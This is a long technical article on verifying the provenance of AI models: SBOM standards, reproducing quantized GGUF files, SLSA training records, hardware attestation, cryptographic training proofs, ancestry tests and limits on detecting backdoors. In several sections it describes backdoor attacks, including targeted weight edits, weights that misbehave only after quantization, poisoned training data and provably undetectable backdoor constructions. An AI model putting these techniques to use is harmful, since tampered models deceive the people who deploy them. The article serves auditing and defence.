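The current baseline is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its foreign partners published on 29 July 2026. They want an SBOM to include a digest for each component, cover indirect dependencies, and state explicitly when information is unknown or withheld. The two widely used formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for models and datasets.

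The baseline applies to AI software but adds no elements specific to it, and it fits models poorly in two places. It defines a dependency as a component that another component needs to operate. An adapter depends on its base model in this sense, but a fine-tuned or quantized model runs without the model it was made from. The guidance also lets authors leave out non-code files, which could include weights if read literally.

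Governments have addressed AI separately. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) traces the idea to 2023, when CISA noted that SBOMs should cover AI models and their data. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) followed in June 2025 with the general concept and some broad categories of information. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) turned these into a list of minimum elements in seven groups, which cover the SBOM itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. The elements most useful for tracing ancestry are:

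| Element | What it records | Weakness for an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Model hash value | A digest of the weights or other model files | Identifies the listed model, not its parent |
| Model producer | The companies that trained or fine-tuned the model | Names companies, not versions |
| Lineage | The model's predecessors and known derivatives | Part of a general description, with no digest required |
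| Dependency relationship | Whether one component includes another or is "largely derived" from it | Doesn't describe how the derivation happened |
| Dataset hash and provenance | Which data went into training and where they came from | Few publishers release this |

The phrase "largely derived" fits fine-tuned and quantized models much better than CISA's definition does. An author can also record the parent as a separate model, which would give the parent a digest. However, the list is voluntary, and ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, expects it to change as AI develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

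Better forms won't help if publishers don't supply the information. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) reports the results of running an open-source generator on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The resulting AI bills of materials averaged 54.3 points out of 100 for completeness, and none scored above 68.7. Even these scores overstate completeness, because 20 of the points are for required fields, such as a serial number, that every file had. Coverage of the model-card fields, including training data and limitations, averaged 19.5 percent.

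The generator builds the bill of materials from the repository's own metadata and model card. If the hobbyist names the wrong parent model there, the bill of materials will contain the same error, and signing it won't correct that.

### What it takes to repeat a conversion

An auditor can check some conversions by repeating them, without relying on anyone's statement. Reproducible builds apply the same idea to software. A third party compiles the source code again and compares the result with the published program. If every byte matches, the publisher can't have added anything during the build. Debian, a major Linux distribution, reproduced over 96 percent of its packages in its tests of one release.

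Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, measured how far this is possible for GGUF files. They treat the file that people run as the output of a function:

`Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)`

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Q | The quantized file |
| T | The conversion |
| W | The source weights at full precision |
| θ | The recipe, meaning which precision each group of weights gets |
| C | Calibration data, which record how much each weight matters when the model processes sample text |
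| M | Other components, such as the tokenizer, chat template and metadata |
| E | The build environment, including the version of the quantizing program, the compiler, the processor type and the arithmetic settings |

In August 2026 they took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, dropped two that had no GGUF weights, and checked what each of the others disclosed:

| What the repository disclosed or linked to | Repositories, out of 198 |
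|---|---|
| Obtainable source weights and any calibration data used | 148 |
| The version of the quantizing program, stated on the card | 19 |
| The compiler, processor type or relevant arithmetic setting | 0 |
| Everything a third party needs for an exact rebuild | 0 |

The 148 is an upper limit because it includes repositories whose declared base model has public weights. For a quantized fine-tune, those may be the weights from before the fine-tuning. GGUF has no field for the build environment, which partly explains the zero, but publishers could have put the information on the model card and none did.

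Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four of the repositories, all by one publisher who discloses more than most. They compared only the weight data, because the quantizing program writes local file paths into the metadata. With only the information on the cards, they reproduced one of the eight files. After they supplied two missing details, they reproduced seven on an x86 processor, the usual kind in PCs and servers, and five on an Arm processor.

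One missing detail was the quantization recipe, which sets the precision of each group of weights. A card might give the format as "Q4_K_M" when the publisher had kept some groups at higher precision than the standard version of that format does. The file's header lists the precisions actually used, so an auditor can copy them from there.

The other was a compiler setting for calculations of the form `a × b + c`. Some processors round after the multiplication and again after the addition, while others do both operations at once and round only at the end. The results differ very slightly, but quantization can amplify the difference. Quantization stores weights in small blocks, each with a shared scale, so that a weight is roughly the scale times a small whole number. The program tries several scales and keeps the one with the smallest error. When two scales are nearly tied, a tiny rounding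 difference can change which one the program keeps, which changes the stored numbers for the whole block.

The eighth file came from an older version of the quantizing program, whose output also depends on the processor's instruction set. Liu and Tsai tried six configurations but did not find the one the publisher had used.

When the researchers recomputed one set of calibration data from the same text, the values differed by a median of about 0.005 percent, which was enough to change 141 of the file's 335 groups of weights. A publisher therefore has to release the exact calibration file and its digest, not just a description of how to make it.

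Most of this looks easy to fix for new files. In a separate test, turning off the combined operation in the compiler made the output identical on both kinds of processor for all four formats. The loss in quality was too small to measure reliably. A proposal to make this setting the default in llama.cpp, the program used to make many GGUF files, was still open in September 2026.

### Why signing the converted file isn't enough

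The hobbyist could sign `fast-quants/summarizer-GGUF`, but the signature would not prove that the file came from `example-lab`'s weights, because anyone can sign a file after tampering with it. Valid signatures from `example-lab` on its weights (W) and from the hobbyist on the GGUF file (Q) would still not verify the conversion from W to Q.

Liu and Tsai propose that whoever converts a model should sign a list of the inputs: the digest of W, the recipe, the calibration data, the other components and the build environment. Anyone could then repeat the conversion and compare digests. A few independent rebuilders could publish their results in a public log, so that ordinary users wouldn't have to repeat the conversion themselves. SLSA provenance already has general-purpose fields that could hold this information, but doesn't require publishers to include it.

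A close but inexact rebuild doesn't rule out tampering. Honest rebuilds in one common format differed in about 0.2 percent of weights, mostly by tiny amounts, whereas crude tampering tends to make larger changes. But Liu and Tsai also made a set of small, targeted edits to the weights for a single word. The altered model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their statistical tests detected the edits.

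Checking a random sample is no safer. If somebody has altered *m* of a file's *N* blocks and the auditor recomputes *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one altered block is roughly 1 − e^(−*km*/*N*) when the sample is a small part of the file. A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million blocks. If 100 were altered, the auditor would need to recompute about 810,000 blocks for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If only one were altered, the same chance would require recomputing 95 percent of the file, so it makes more sense to rebuild all of it.

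An exact match shows only that Q is a faithful conversion of W. If W contains a backdoor, Q will normally contain it too. Liu and Tsai also cite a 2025 attack, *Mind the Gap*, that prepares full-precision weights to behave normally until somebody quantizes them. The person who runs the conversion may be honest, and the rebuild will still match exactly. They couldn't get the attack's public code to work on a small model, but one failed attempt is little evidence of how well it works elsewhere. Because such an attack may be possible, testing W is no substitute for testing the file that will run.

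Similarly, a signed list would show which calibration data the hobbyist used, but not whether the hobbyist chose them to damage the model.

### How vulnerable models spread to their descendants

Ancestry also matters when somebody finds a problem in an older model. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, followed 16,977 Hugging Face models that appeared in a database of security warnings from the company Protect AI. Most of the flagged models had no recorded descendants:

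| Measure | Number |
|---|---|
| Flagged models | 16,977 |
| Flagged models with at least one fine-tuned child | 136 |
| Children of those models | 419 |
| Children that also had a warning | 43 |
| Downloads of the children | 22,963 |

These are probably underestimates. The researchers found the children through `base_model` entries, so they missed every descendant whose uploader left the field blank.

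The low number of warnings among the children is also weak evidence that they are safe. One popular sentiment classifier, flagged for its pickle file, had 24 children. Only four of them had switched to safetensors, and scanners hadn't examined most of the others. An auditor who finds a warning on a parent should therefore check its children directly, even if they have no warnings.

A warning on a base model doesn't prove that a model derived from it is unsafe, though. The flagged models include one that Hugging Face made for testing, and a warning about a pickle file may no longer apply once someone has saved the weights as safetensors. But a backdoor in the weights could survive the conversion.

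CISA wants companies to be able to rule out a newly reported software flaw if the affected component isn't in their SBOM. Companies can't do the same with model cards, because so many cards don't name a parent model.

### Testing ancestry from weights and outputs

An auditor who can download both a declared parent and its child can compare them directly. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so the child's weights stay close to the parent's, while models trained from different random starting weights lack this resemblance. Critics of Reflection-70B used this kind of comparison. The *modelDNA* tool compares small samples of weights, so it doesn't need either model in full. It builds on at least ten studies that found traces of ancestry after fine-tuning, merging or quantization.

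For merged models, the tool can also estimate the proportion contributed by each parent. If a merge is a weighted average of known parents, each of its weights satisfies an equation such as `merged = p × A + (1 − p) × B`. The tool calculates the proportions that best fit these equations across a sample of weights. Its developers checked the method against merges whose recipes were public. However, an auditor has to supply the candidate parents, and an undeclared parent could distort the estimate.

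Other tests use only a model's outputs, which is useful when the weights are unavailable. *Stemma* (2026) evaluates one such test on 770 pairs of models, 98 related and 672 unrelated. It reports how many related pairs the test finds at a 1 percent false positive rate, which would mean wrongly matching about seven of the unrelated pairs. That rate may be acceptable for checking a single declared parent, but searching 3 million models on the hub could produce around 30,000 false matches.

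*Stemma* also counts a pair as related if both models belong to the same family, so a positive result is evidence of a common origin but doesn't establish which model is the parent. *TokenPrint* (2026), which compares models through their outputs, has a similar limit. Its similarity scores followed the documented relationships in a collection of 32 models, but *TokenPrint* cautions that evidence from outputs can't reliably establish exact provenance.

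*Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026) measured the distance between the two image models in each of 153 pairs and compared it with their distance in the documented family tree. The correlation was 0.46, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the pairs in the same order. This is far too weak to place a model at an exact point in the tree.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tests whether a model descends from a base model by using the order in which the base model saw its training examples. Later examples leave a stronger trace than earlier ones, and the trace persists in descendants. Because developers shuffle the examples at random, an unrelated model should show no link to that order except by chance. The researchers can calculate how likely a chance link is, which puts a provable limit on false positives. However, the test requires the training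 order, which few developers publish.

*Provable Model Provenance Set* presents a method for tracing models that may have several ancestors. The method selects a set of candidates that should include all the true relatives, with a confidence level chosen in advance. At 95 percent, the set would miss a relative in at most about one case in 20, but this guarantee covers only relatives that the auditor included among the candidates.

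The method in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) requires every intermediate model to be present and to have exactly one parent. Neither condition holds on a public hub, because publishers delete some models, keep some private and merge others.

These tests all work best for catching false declarations. If the summarizer's weights look nothing like those of its declared parent, the auditor has good reason to reject it. A match shows where the model started, but a fine-tune with a backdoor would match just as well.

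### Working back to a signed ancestor

An auditor can trace a model in five steps:

1. **List the declared ancestors.** Follow the `base_model` entries upward until they reach a model with a valid signature from its publisher. Pin each ancestor to a commit and record its digests. If the card doesn't give the parent's version, ask the uploader.
2. **Test each declared link.** Compare the weights of parent and child where both are available. Use tests based on outputs only as supporting evidence.
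3. **Look up warnings about every ancestor.** Check whether the problem still applies to the file under audit.
4. **Repeat the conversions.** Rebuild the published file if its inputs are available, or make a new one from the source weights.
5. **Record every link**, including those that nobody could verify.

Making a new file is often easier than reproducing the published one, because the auditor doesn't have to guess the original compiler settings. llama.cpp can quantize a model on an ordinary processor. The auditor downloads the source weights, checks their signature or digests, runs a pinned version of the program and records all the inputs. The new file won't match the published one, but it doesn't need to. The same approach works for adapters and for merges with a published recipe, as long as the auditor checks every parent first.

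Fine-tuning is much harder to repeat, since it requires the training data and a new training run. For the hobbyist's file, the finished record might look like this:

| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The lab published the base model | Valid signature from the lab | Verified |
| `example-lab` started from that base model | Model card, and a close match between the weights | Supported, but the exact version is unknown |
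| `example-lab` trained it only on legal documents | Model card | Not verified |
| `fast-quants` converted the summarizer faithfully | No record of the build environment, and the rebuild didn't match | Not verified |

The failed rebuild doesn't prove that the hobbyist tampered with anything, because a different compiler could have produced the same mismatch. The auditor can discard the hobbyist's file and convert `example-lab`'s weights in-house, which leaves `example-lab`'s training as the main unverified step.

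## Checking how the model was trained

To check `example-lab`'s training, an auditor needs a record that ties the published weights to the code, data and base model behind them. In October 2023, Google's open-source security team proposed that publishers use SLSA provenance for this. The team treats a training run as a build, because it turns inputs into an output, and the training data as a dependency. The team thinks SLSA needs no special extension for machine learning, but does need better ways to describe datasets and pretrained models.

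Google argues that users need to know how a publisher made a model, because inspecting the finished model can't settle whether somebody has put bad behaviour into it. A training record could reveal, for example, that the publisher had cut training short, or show which models need retraining after someone finds a flaw in a training library.

### A provenance record for one training run

SLSA's format already has fields for most of this information. Suppose `example-lab` fine-tuned its summarizer on a rented training service. An abridged record might look like this:

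| Part of the record | SLSA field | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Output | `subject` | `model.safetensors`, with its digest |
| Builder | `builder` | The training service `example-cloud/trainer` |
| Kind of job | `buildType` | Fine-tuning |
| Parameters | `externalParameters` | Three passes through the data, learning rate 0.00001, random seed 17 |
| Training code | `resolvedDependencies` | `example-lab/train-summarizer`, with the exact commit |
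| Software environment | `resolvedDependencies` | A container image, with its digest |
| Dataset | `resolvedDependencies` | 52,000 legal documents with summaries, with a digest |
| Base model | `resolvedDependencies` | `large-lab/base-8b`, with its digest |

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) also proposes recording how the training program sampled the data, which type of chip it ran on, when it started and finished, and a checksum of the training logs.

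The auditor verifies the record's signature, then checks that the output digest matches the pinned file and that the base model's digest matches the large lab's signed release. The second match identifies the version of the base model that `example-lab` started from, which the model card didn't specify. As with any SLSA record, the auditor also checks that the builder and code repository are the expected ones.

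The strength of this evidence depends on the Build level:

| Build level | What it would establish about this run | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | The lab has a record of the run, which helps it catch mistakes such as uploading the wrong checkpoint | Anyone at the lab could enter a different dataset digest |
| L2 | The training service generated and signed the record, so swapping the weights afterwards causes a mismatch | Somebody who controls the job might interfere while the service is writing the record |
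| L3 | Other jobs can't influence the run, and the training script can't reach the signing key | The script may use data that the record leaves out |

At L3, SLSA lets a build fetch more inputs while it runs, and the list of dependencies only has to be complete on a best-effort basis. This gap matters more for models than for ordinary programs. The training script could download another thousand documents after the job starts, while the record lists only the original dataset. An auditor can look for this by reading the script at the recorded commit. An early draft of SLSA had a fourth level that ruled out undeclared inputs, and a future version may bring it back.

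### Where training differs from a software build

**Who runs the builder.** The example assumes an independent training service, but labs that train on their own clusters also produce their own records. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), explains that high SLSA levels require the program that generates provenance to run outside the control of whoever starts the job. The paper recommends existing build services, such as GitHub Actions, only for training that doesn't need GPUs or similar AI chips, and concludes that publishers will need reusable training services that support those chips.

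A lab can't solve this by starting a training job from GitHub and running it on its own cluster. SLSA's requirements apply to every system that supplies information for the record, including the cluster, which supplies the digest of the finished weights. A large company can at least separate the people who train models from those who run the platform. In 2024, Google was starting to sign records that tie each model to the service account that trained it, so that an insider can't replace a model unnoticed. Outsiders would still have to trust Google's platform.

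Training a large model can take weeks. Chaudhuri and colleagues say training is often a series of improvised steps that no central configuration records. Engineers may restart from a saved checkpoint after a crash or change the learning rate when progress stalls. Because starting again is expensive, many training libraries also let engineers load new data or code into a run already under way. A record of the initial settings would then not match the run that produced the model.

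A publisher could treat each restart of training as a new build, with the last checkpoint as its base model. Google's signing library can sign every checkpoint, which prevents an attacker from inserting a corrupted one during an interruption. This is off by default because checkpoints can be huge and signing them can slow training.

**Missing data.** A dataset digest is useful only to someone who can get the same data. Many publishers keep their training data secret. Others publish a list of web addresses, but some of the pages may have changed or disappeared. Chaudhuri and colleagues add that teams often clean, copy or extend a dataset without giving it a new version number.

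Even with access to the data, an auditor can't use a single digest of the whole dataset to check whether it contains a particular document. Recording each document separately would make that possible but take more space and effort, and the white paper leaves the choice open. For secret data, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the publisher commits to a fixed dataset and set of weights, proves that training on the dataset produced the weights, and can later answer an auditor's questions about them.

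A language model usually goes through pretraining on a large body of text, fine-tuning on example conversations, and reinforcement learning, in which it learns from scores given to its own answers. Each stage needs its own record, which lists the previous stage's output as the base model. A SLSA level covers only one build, so a final stage at L3 may start from a model with no record. Auditors should therefore report each stage's level separately.

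### Why a repeated run gives different weights

The most direct way to check a training record is to run the training again and compare digests. On ordinary hardware, the digests will usually differ because of rounding, even if everyone is honest. Rounding also makes quantized files hard to reproduce.

Training uses numbers stored with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. In the common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A GPU splits long sums into many parts, and different chips may combine the parts in different orders. Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so small differences spread and accumulate. *Hawkeye* (2026) points out that even a correct computation may not match an auditor's repetition of it bit for bit.

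Software can force the additions into a fixed order, but this slows training. According to *DASH* (2026), the deterministic mode of one widely used component can reduce throughput by up to 37.9 percent. Companies increasingly accept this slowdown because repeatable runs make errors easier to find. The *LongCat-Flash-Omni Technical Report* (2025), for example, describes a training system with deterministic computation, communication and data flow. A lab with such a system can repeat its own runs, but an outside auditor with different chips also needs the arithmetic to match across hardware.

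Reinforcement learning is also hard to repeat exactly because the model's own answers become part of its training material, so the lab must reproduce those answers too. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that making a model's answers repeatable reduced throughput by about 61.5 percent in a first version and about 34 percent in a later one. Developers have since extended the method to reinforcement learning. The paper calls exact reproducibility a "tractable engineering problem", which seems fair for a lab that plans for it from the start. The method doesn't help with models that labs have already trained without these precautions.

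### Evidence from the hardware

A lab's control over its own cluster matters less if the chips can produce evidence that the lab can't forge. Some processors offer a trusted execution environment (TEE), which isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. For a training run, it works roughly like this:

1. The processor computes a digest of the software before the protected environment starts.
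2. The training program computes digests of the dataset and base model as it loads them, and of the new weights when it finishes.
3. The hardware puts all these digests into a report and signs it with a key that the machine's operator can't read.
4. The auditor checks the signature and compares the software's digest with that of a known training program.

Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, built a system that applies this to a series of training stages. Each stage produces a signed attestation that includes the digests of the attestations for its inputs, so an auditor can trace the finished model back to the original data. A public log stores the attestations. The researchers tested Atlas by fine-tuning BERT (an older language model) and a model that ranks search results. Atlas increased training time by less than 8 percent, though they call their performance tests preliminary.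 It relied on Intel's TDX technology for protected virtual machines and didn't fully cover GPUs, which do most of the computation in training large models.

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, combined TDX with an Nvidia H100 GPU that has its own protected mode. They also dealt with datasets that don't fit in protected memory. Their system computes a digest of each record as the training program reads it from disk, then combines these digests in a way that doesn't depend on the order of reading. The table shows how much time the measurements added:

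| Task | Model | Dataset in protected memory | Dataset read from disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | GPT-2, 124 million weights | 0.014% | 5.61% |
| Fine-tuning | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.19% | 1.40% |
| Fine-tuning | Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0.10% | 2.09% |
| Fine-tuning | Phi-4-mini, 3.8 billion | 0.17% | 2.27% |

These figures exclude the overhead of the protected environment itself, because the comparison runs also used it. Spoczynski and colleagues cite earlier work that put that overhead below 10 percent for fine-tuning models such as Llama 2. On this evidence, `example-lab` could attest to a run like the summarizer's with little extra overhead. The tests used a single GPU, so they can't show how the method would perform on a cluster of thousands. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) considers older GPUs without a protected mode. Its design runs the heavy calculations on the unprotected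 GPU and repeats a random sample of them inside a protected processor.

Hardware attestation shifts the auditor's trust from the lab to Intel and Nvidia. *Atlas* and *PAL\*M* do not cover physical attacks on the hardware. A lab that trains on its own cluster has physical access to every machine, so the evidence is weakest in the case where the auditor has most reason to want it. The evidence is stronger when the lab trains in a cloud company's data centre, provided that the company isn't colluding with the lab.

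The other limit is that the hardware measures the software only at the start, so an attacker who later exploits a flaw in a training library can change the run without changing that measurement. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026), by some of the same researchers, describes this problem and addresses it by monitoring what a program writes to memory while it runs. So far they have measured this method on requests to small classifiers, with average run-time overheads of 1.07× and 2.13×, but not on training a language model.

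This evidence is useful only if somebody acts on it. Tan and colleagues propose a gate that checks a model's attestations before an organization trains with or deploys the model, then allows, quarantines or blocks it. The gate quarantines models with too little evidence. The paper describes the design and an evaluation plan but has no measurements yet.

### Cryptographic proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets a publisher show that a computation followed stated rules without revealing the data or weights or asking anyone to trust a chipmaker. The publisher first commits to the inputs, which fixes them without disclosing them. A program then translates the training step into a very large set of equations and produces a short proof that all of them hold. The proof is quick to check but extremely slow to produce.

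Proving complete training runs is still impractical for large language models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes per training step for VGG-11, an image-recognition network. *VeriLoRA* (2025) and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reduce the work by covering only adapter training, which leaves the base model's weights unchanged. *zkLLMPoT* leaves out the training history. The publisher commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses test material, and the publisher proves the model's score on it.

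| System | What it proves | Model size | Time to produce a proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *VeriLoRA* | One step of adapter training on one example | 3 to 13 billion weights | 122 to 249 seconds, plus 156 to 554 for commitments | Under 4 seconds |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One step of adapter training on 2,048 tokens | Not reported | 17 to 31 seconds | Under 0.2 seconds for the final proof |
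| *zkLLMPoT* | A finished model's test score | 1.1 to 13 billion weights | 41 to 131 seconds for the parts measured | Under 0.5 seconds |

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) estimate in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that *VeriLoRA*'s proofs take about a thousand times as long as the training steps. At that speed, proving one pass through `example-lab`'s 52,000 documents, processed one at a time on a single GPU, would take about 73 days for a model with 3 billion weights and about 150 days for one with 13 billion, not counting the time for commitments. Chantasantitam and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 with hardware attestation on a dataset of about the same size in roughly four and a half hours. These times aren't directly comparable, because the researchers used different hardware and settings.

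*zkLLMPoT* adds little for a model from a public hub. It is meant to prove a score while keeping the weights secret, but an auditor who has downloaded the weights can run the test themselves.

### Repeating the training

Repetition is much cheaper than a cryptographic proof if the auditor can get the data. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, designed a system in which a customer gives the same training job to two or more providers. If their results match, the customer accepts them. If two providers disagree, a referee finds out which one is wrong:

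1. Both providers send digests of the checkpoints that they saved during training.
2. The referee finds the first checkpoint where the digests differ.
3. The providers repeat only the stretch before it and save more checkpoints, until they have narrowed the disagreement to a single training step.
4. They compare digests of each operation within that step.
5. The referee recalculates the first operation on which they disagree.

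The referee needs only a small fraction of the computing power used for training. With 20 checkpoints per round, the providers have to repeat less than 6 percent of the run. The result is correct as long as at least one provider is honest.

This works only if honest providers get identical results on different hardware, so Arun and colleagues wrote a library, RepOps, that always performs the additions in the same order. It increased the running time of a Llama model with a billion weights by about 60 percent. Since at least two providers do the whole job, the total computation more than doubles, but a zero-knowledge proof would require far more.

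An auditor can also act as the second provider, as in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), and repeat the training. This is realistic for a small fine-tuning job like the summarizer's if `example-lab` shares its code and data and made the original run repeatable, but few auditors could afford to repeat the pretraining of a large base model. SLSA allows a hosted platform to generate L2 provenance after the fact by reproducing the build.

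### What publishers release today

No widely used model on a public hub appears to come with training provenance that an outsider can verify. Sun and Evans (2026), of Dell, wrote in the summary of an October 2026 talk that AI models "remain outside established provenance frameworks" such as SLSA. But Spoczynski and colleagues noted in 2025 that developers were beginning to use SLSA for fine-tuning, and Sun and Evans combined SLSA, Sigstore and hardware attestation in a working pipeline.

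Signing a model doesn't fill this gap. When OpenSSF (2025) released its model-signing format, it said it still planned to add information about training-data sources and hardware.

Some publishers release much more than the weights. The Allen Institute for AI, for example, publishes data, code and intermediate checkpoints for its OLMo models. What an outsider can check depends on the contents of the release:

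| What the publisher releases | What an outsider can check about training |
|---|---|
| Weights only | Very little beyond signs of a related base model |
| Weights, data and code | What the data contain, what the script does, and whether a new run gives a similar model |
| The same, plus checkpoints and repeatable arithmetic | Whether a particular stretch of training produced exactly the published result |

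*OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a model in the last group. Its developers made every training operation repeatable bit for bit. They released the complete pretraining dataset, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a program for replaying any step on ordinary hardware, including a consumer GPU or an Apple computer. The main calculations ran several times slower than in a standard setup. The release depends on RepOps, which the paper calls proprietary, so an auditor should find out whether outsiders can inspect its source.

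Replaying a few stretches at random gives only limited assurance. If somebody tampered with one stretch of 100 steps, only a replay of that stretch would reveal it, because every later stretch starts from the altered checkpoint and would match. In a run with 1,000 stretches, an auditor who replays 50 has a 5 percent chance of finding the altered one. A public release helps because many people can divide the replays and publish their results.

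Published training data are useful even when the training run cannot be replayed exactly, because people can read and search them. An auditor who suspects that a coding model reacts to a certain company's name can search the data for that name. If only the weights are published, the auditor has to try prompts and check the answers.

### What a perfect record leaves open

If a publisher provides an L3 record for every stage and an auditor reproduces the weights exactly, the auditor knows that the recorded data and code produced the weights. The auditor still doesn't know whether the data were clean or the model is safe.

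A publisher could still have planted a backdoor through the dataset, and an exact replay would reproduce it. An honest publisher could unknowingly collect poisoned documents from the web and end up with the same record. A small number of these documents may be enough to create a backdoor. Chaudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that reviewing a large dataset after every change may be infeasible, and Tan and colleagues say that integrity checks alone can't rule out backdoors.

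Supporters of provenance can fairly reply that it was never meant to prove an artifact harmless. Its value is clearer after somebody discovers a problem. If researchers found poisoned documents in a popular public dataset, an organization with signed records could search for the dataset's digest and list every affected model within minutes, including models fine-tuned from the affected ones. Maruseac (2025), of Google, describes using such searches to find affected models before they reach production. Without records, the organization would have to rely on model cards, many of which contain little information about training data.

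Records can also help investigators find the cause. Investigators can search the dataset for the trigger, identify who contributed the documents containing it, and retrain the model without those documents. This gives them some of the ability software investigators have to trace an incident to a line of source code.

A signed record also makes it harder for a publisher to change its account of the training data later, even if the data stay secret. If a court or regulator obtains the dataset, it can compare the dataset's digest with the one in the record. According to SLSA, L2 should deter people who face legal or financial risk, such as employees who could lose their jobs. It will have less effect on someone who publishes from an anonymous account they can abandon.

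This is a good argument for keeping records, but it depends on how detailed the records are. If a developer removes a few duplicates from a poisoned dataset, its digest changes, and a search for the original digest misses every model trained on the edited copy. Recording a digest for each document would catch most such copies, although an edited document would still get a new digest. Publishers also have to create the records before anyone knows they will be needed.

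Traceability is much less useful to an auditor who has to approve a model before anyone has found a problem with its data. The auditor can still ask `example-lab` for its training code, the exact base model, the dataset or at least its digest, and a list of restarts and manual changes. If the lab can supply only a written description, the audit record should list the build history as the publisher's own statement, even if the weights are signed.

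## Testing the weights themselves

Even if `example-lab` supplies a perfect training record, the auditor still has to find out how the summarizer behaves. The auditor can do this by running the model, or by examining its weights and activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while running). Researchers have found planted backdoors with both methods, but they have also shown that some backdoors would escape any practical search.

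### Why nobody can review weights line by line

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through dozens of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by its weights, adds up the products and applies a few fixed rules. A single answer can involve billions of weights, and most weights contribute to answers on many subjects. A reviewer who finds the value 0.0173 in the ninth layer can't approve or reject it, because its effect depends on the other weights.

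A backdoor doesn't need its own section of the model either. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights that switch to another language when given a trigger. They listed the ten attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) most important for the trigger and the ten most important for choosing the output language. Depending on the model, roughly three to six heads appeared on both lists. Training had reused parts that the model already needed for ordinary work, as if a program's malicious behavior depended on lines of code that the program also needed to function.

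The size of a change to a model's weights is a poor guide to its effect. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites an attack that altered about 0.00002 percent of the weights in an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model and created a backdoor that worked 94 to 98 percent of the time. A reviewer who compared the original and altered files would find them almost identical.

Conversely, two files can differ almost everywhere and behave the same. Anyone can shuffle the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, without changing the model's answers beyond rounding differences. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that anyone can also rewrite a neural network as another of similar size, one layer deeper, that gives the same output for every input. Further training by the usual method leaves the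 new network's weights exactly as they were, so a user can't count on a little extra training to remove a backdoor.

### What the undetectability theorem proves

The same paper contains the best-known argument that testing weights can fail in principle. In its example, a bank pays a contractor to train a classifier for loan applications. A dishonest contractor delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, the contractor can get any application approved by changing it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount.

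Formally, the backdoor consists of two algorithms. The first trains a classifier *h* and produces a key. The second takes the key and any input *x*, and returns a nearby input *x′* that *h* classifies differently. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish *h* from an honestly trained classifier. A test is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the classifier.

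Goldwasser and colleagues prove two main results, for observers with different access:

| | Observer who can only query the classifier | Observer who has all the weights and the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Any classifier | Networks with one hidden layer, built on random features |
| What it assumes | Secure digital signatures exist | Certain lattice problems are hard to solve, as post-quantum cryptography also assumes |
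| How it works | The classifier contains a signature check that only the key holder can satisfy | The contractor replaces random numbers with numbers that look random but contain a hidden pattern |
| What it guarantees | Nobody without the key can efficiently find an input on which the backdoored and original classifiers differ | No efficient test can tell that there is a backdoor |

A second version of the result for observers with the weights covers another simple kind of network and relies on a different hard problem.

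In the first construction, an auditor with the weights might notice the extra signature check, since the contractor makes no effort to disguise it, but couldn't find an input that sets it off. In the second, the contractor runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, so an accurate record of the code and data would look normal. The paper suggests that the client could supply the random numbers or require proof that nobody rigged them.

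Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party has to assume the risk of a backdoor. This is a fair warning about what a skilled attacker might do, but their result for observers who have the weights doesn't cover a modern language model, whose layers all change during training. They call the construction behind that result a proof of concept and leave open whether the backdoor would survive such training.

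*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the idea to networks with many layers. Under the paper's conditions, the backdoored and honest models are so close statistically that even an observer with unlimited computing power could hardly do better than guess which is which. These strict conditions require the first layer to be a fixed random compression of the input and the later layers not to stretch or shrink differences too much. The backdoor is also of a different kind, as it lets the key holder find very different inputs that produce almost the same output.

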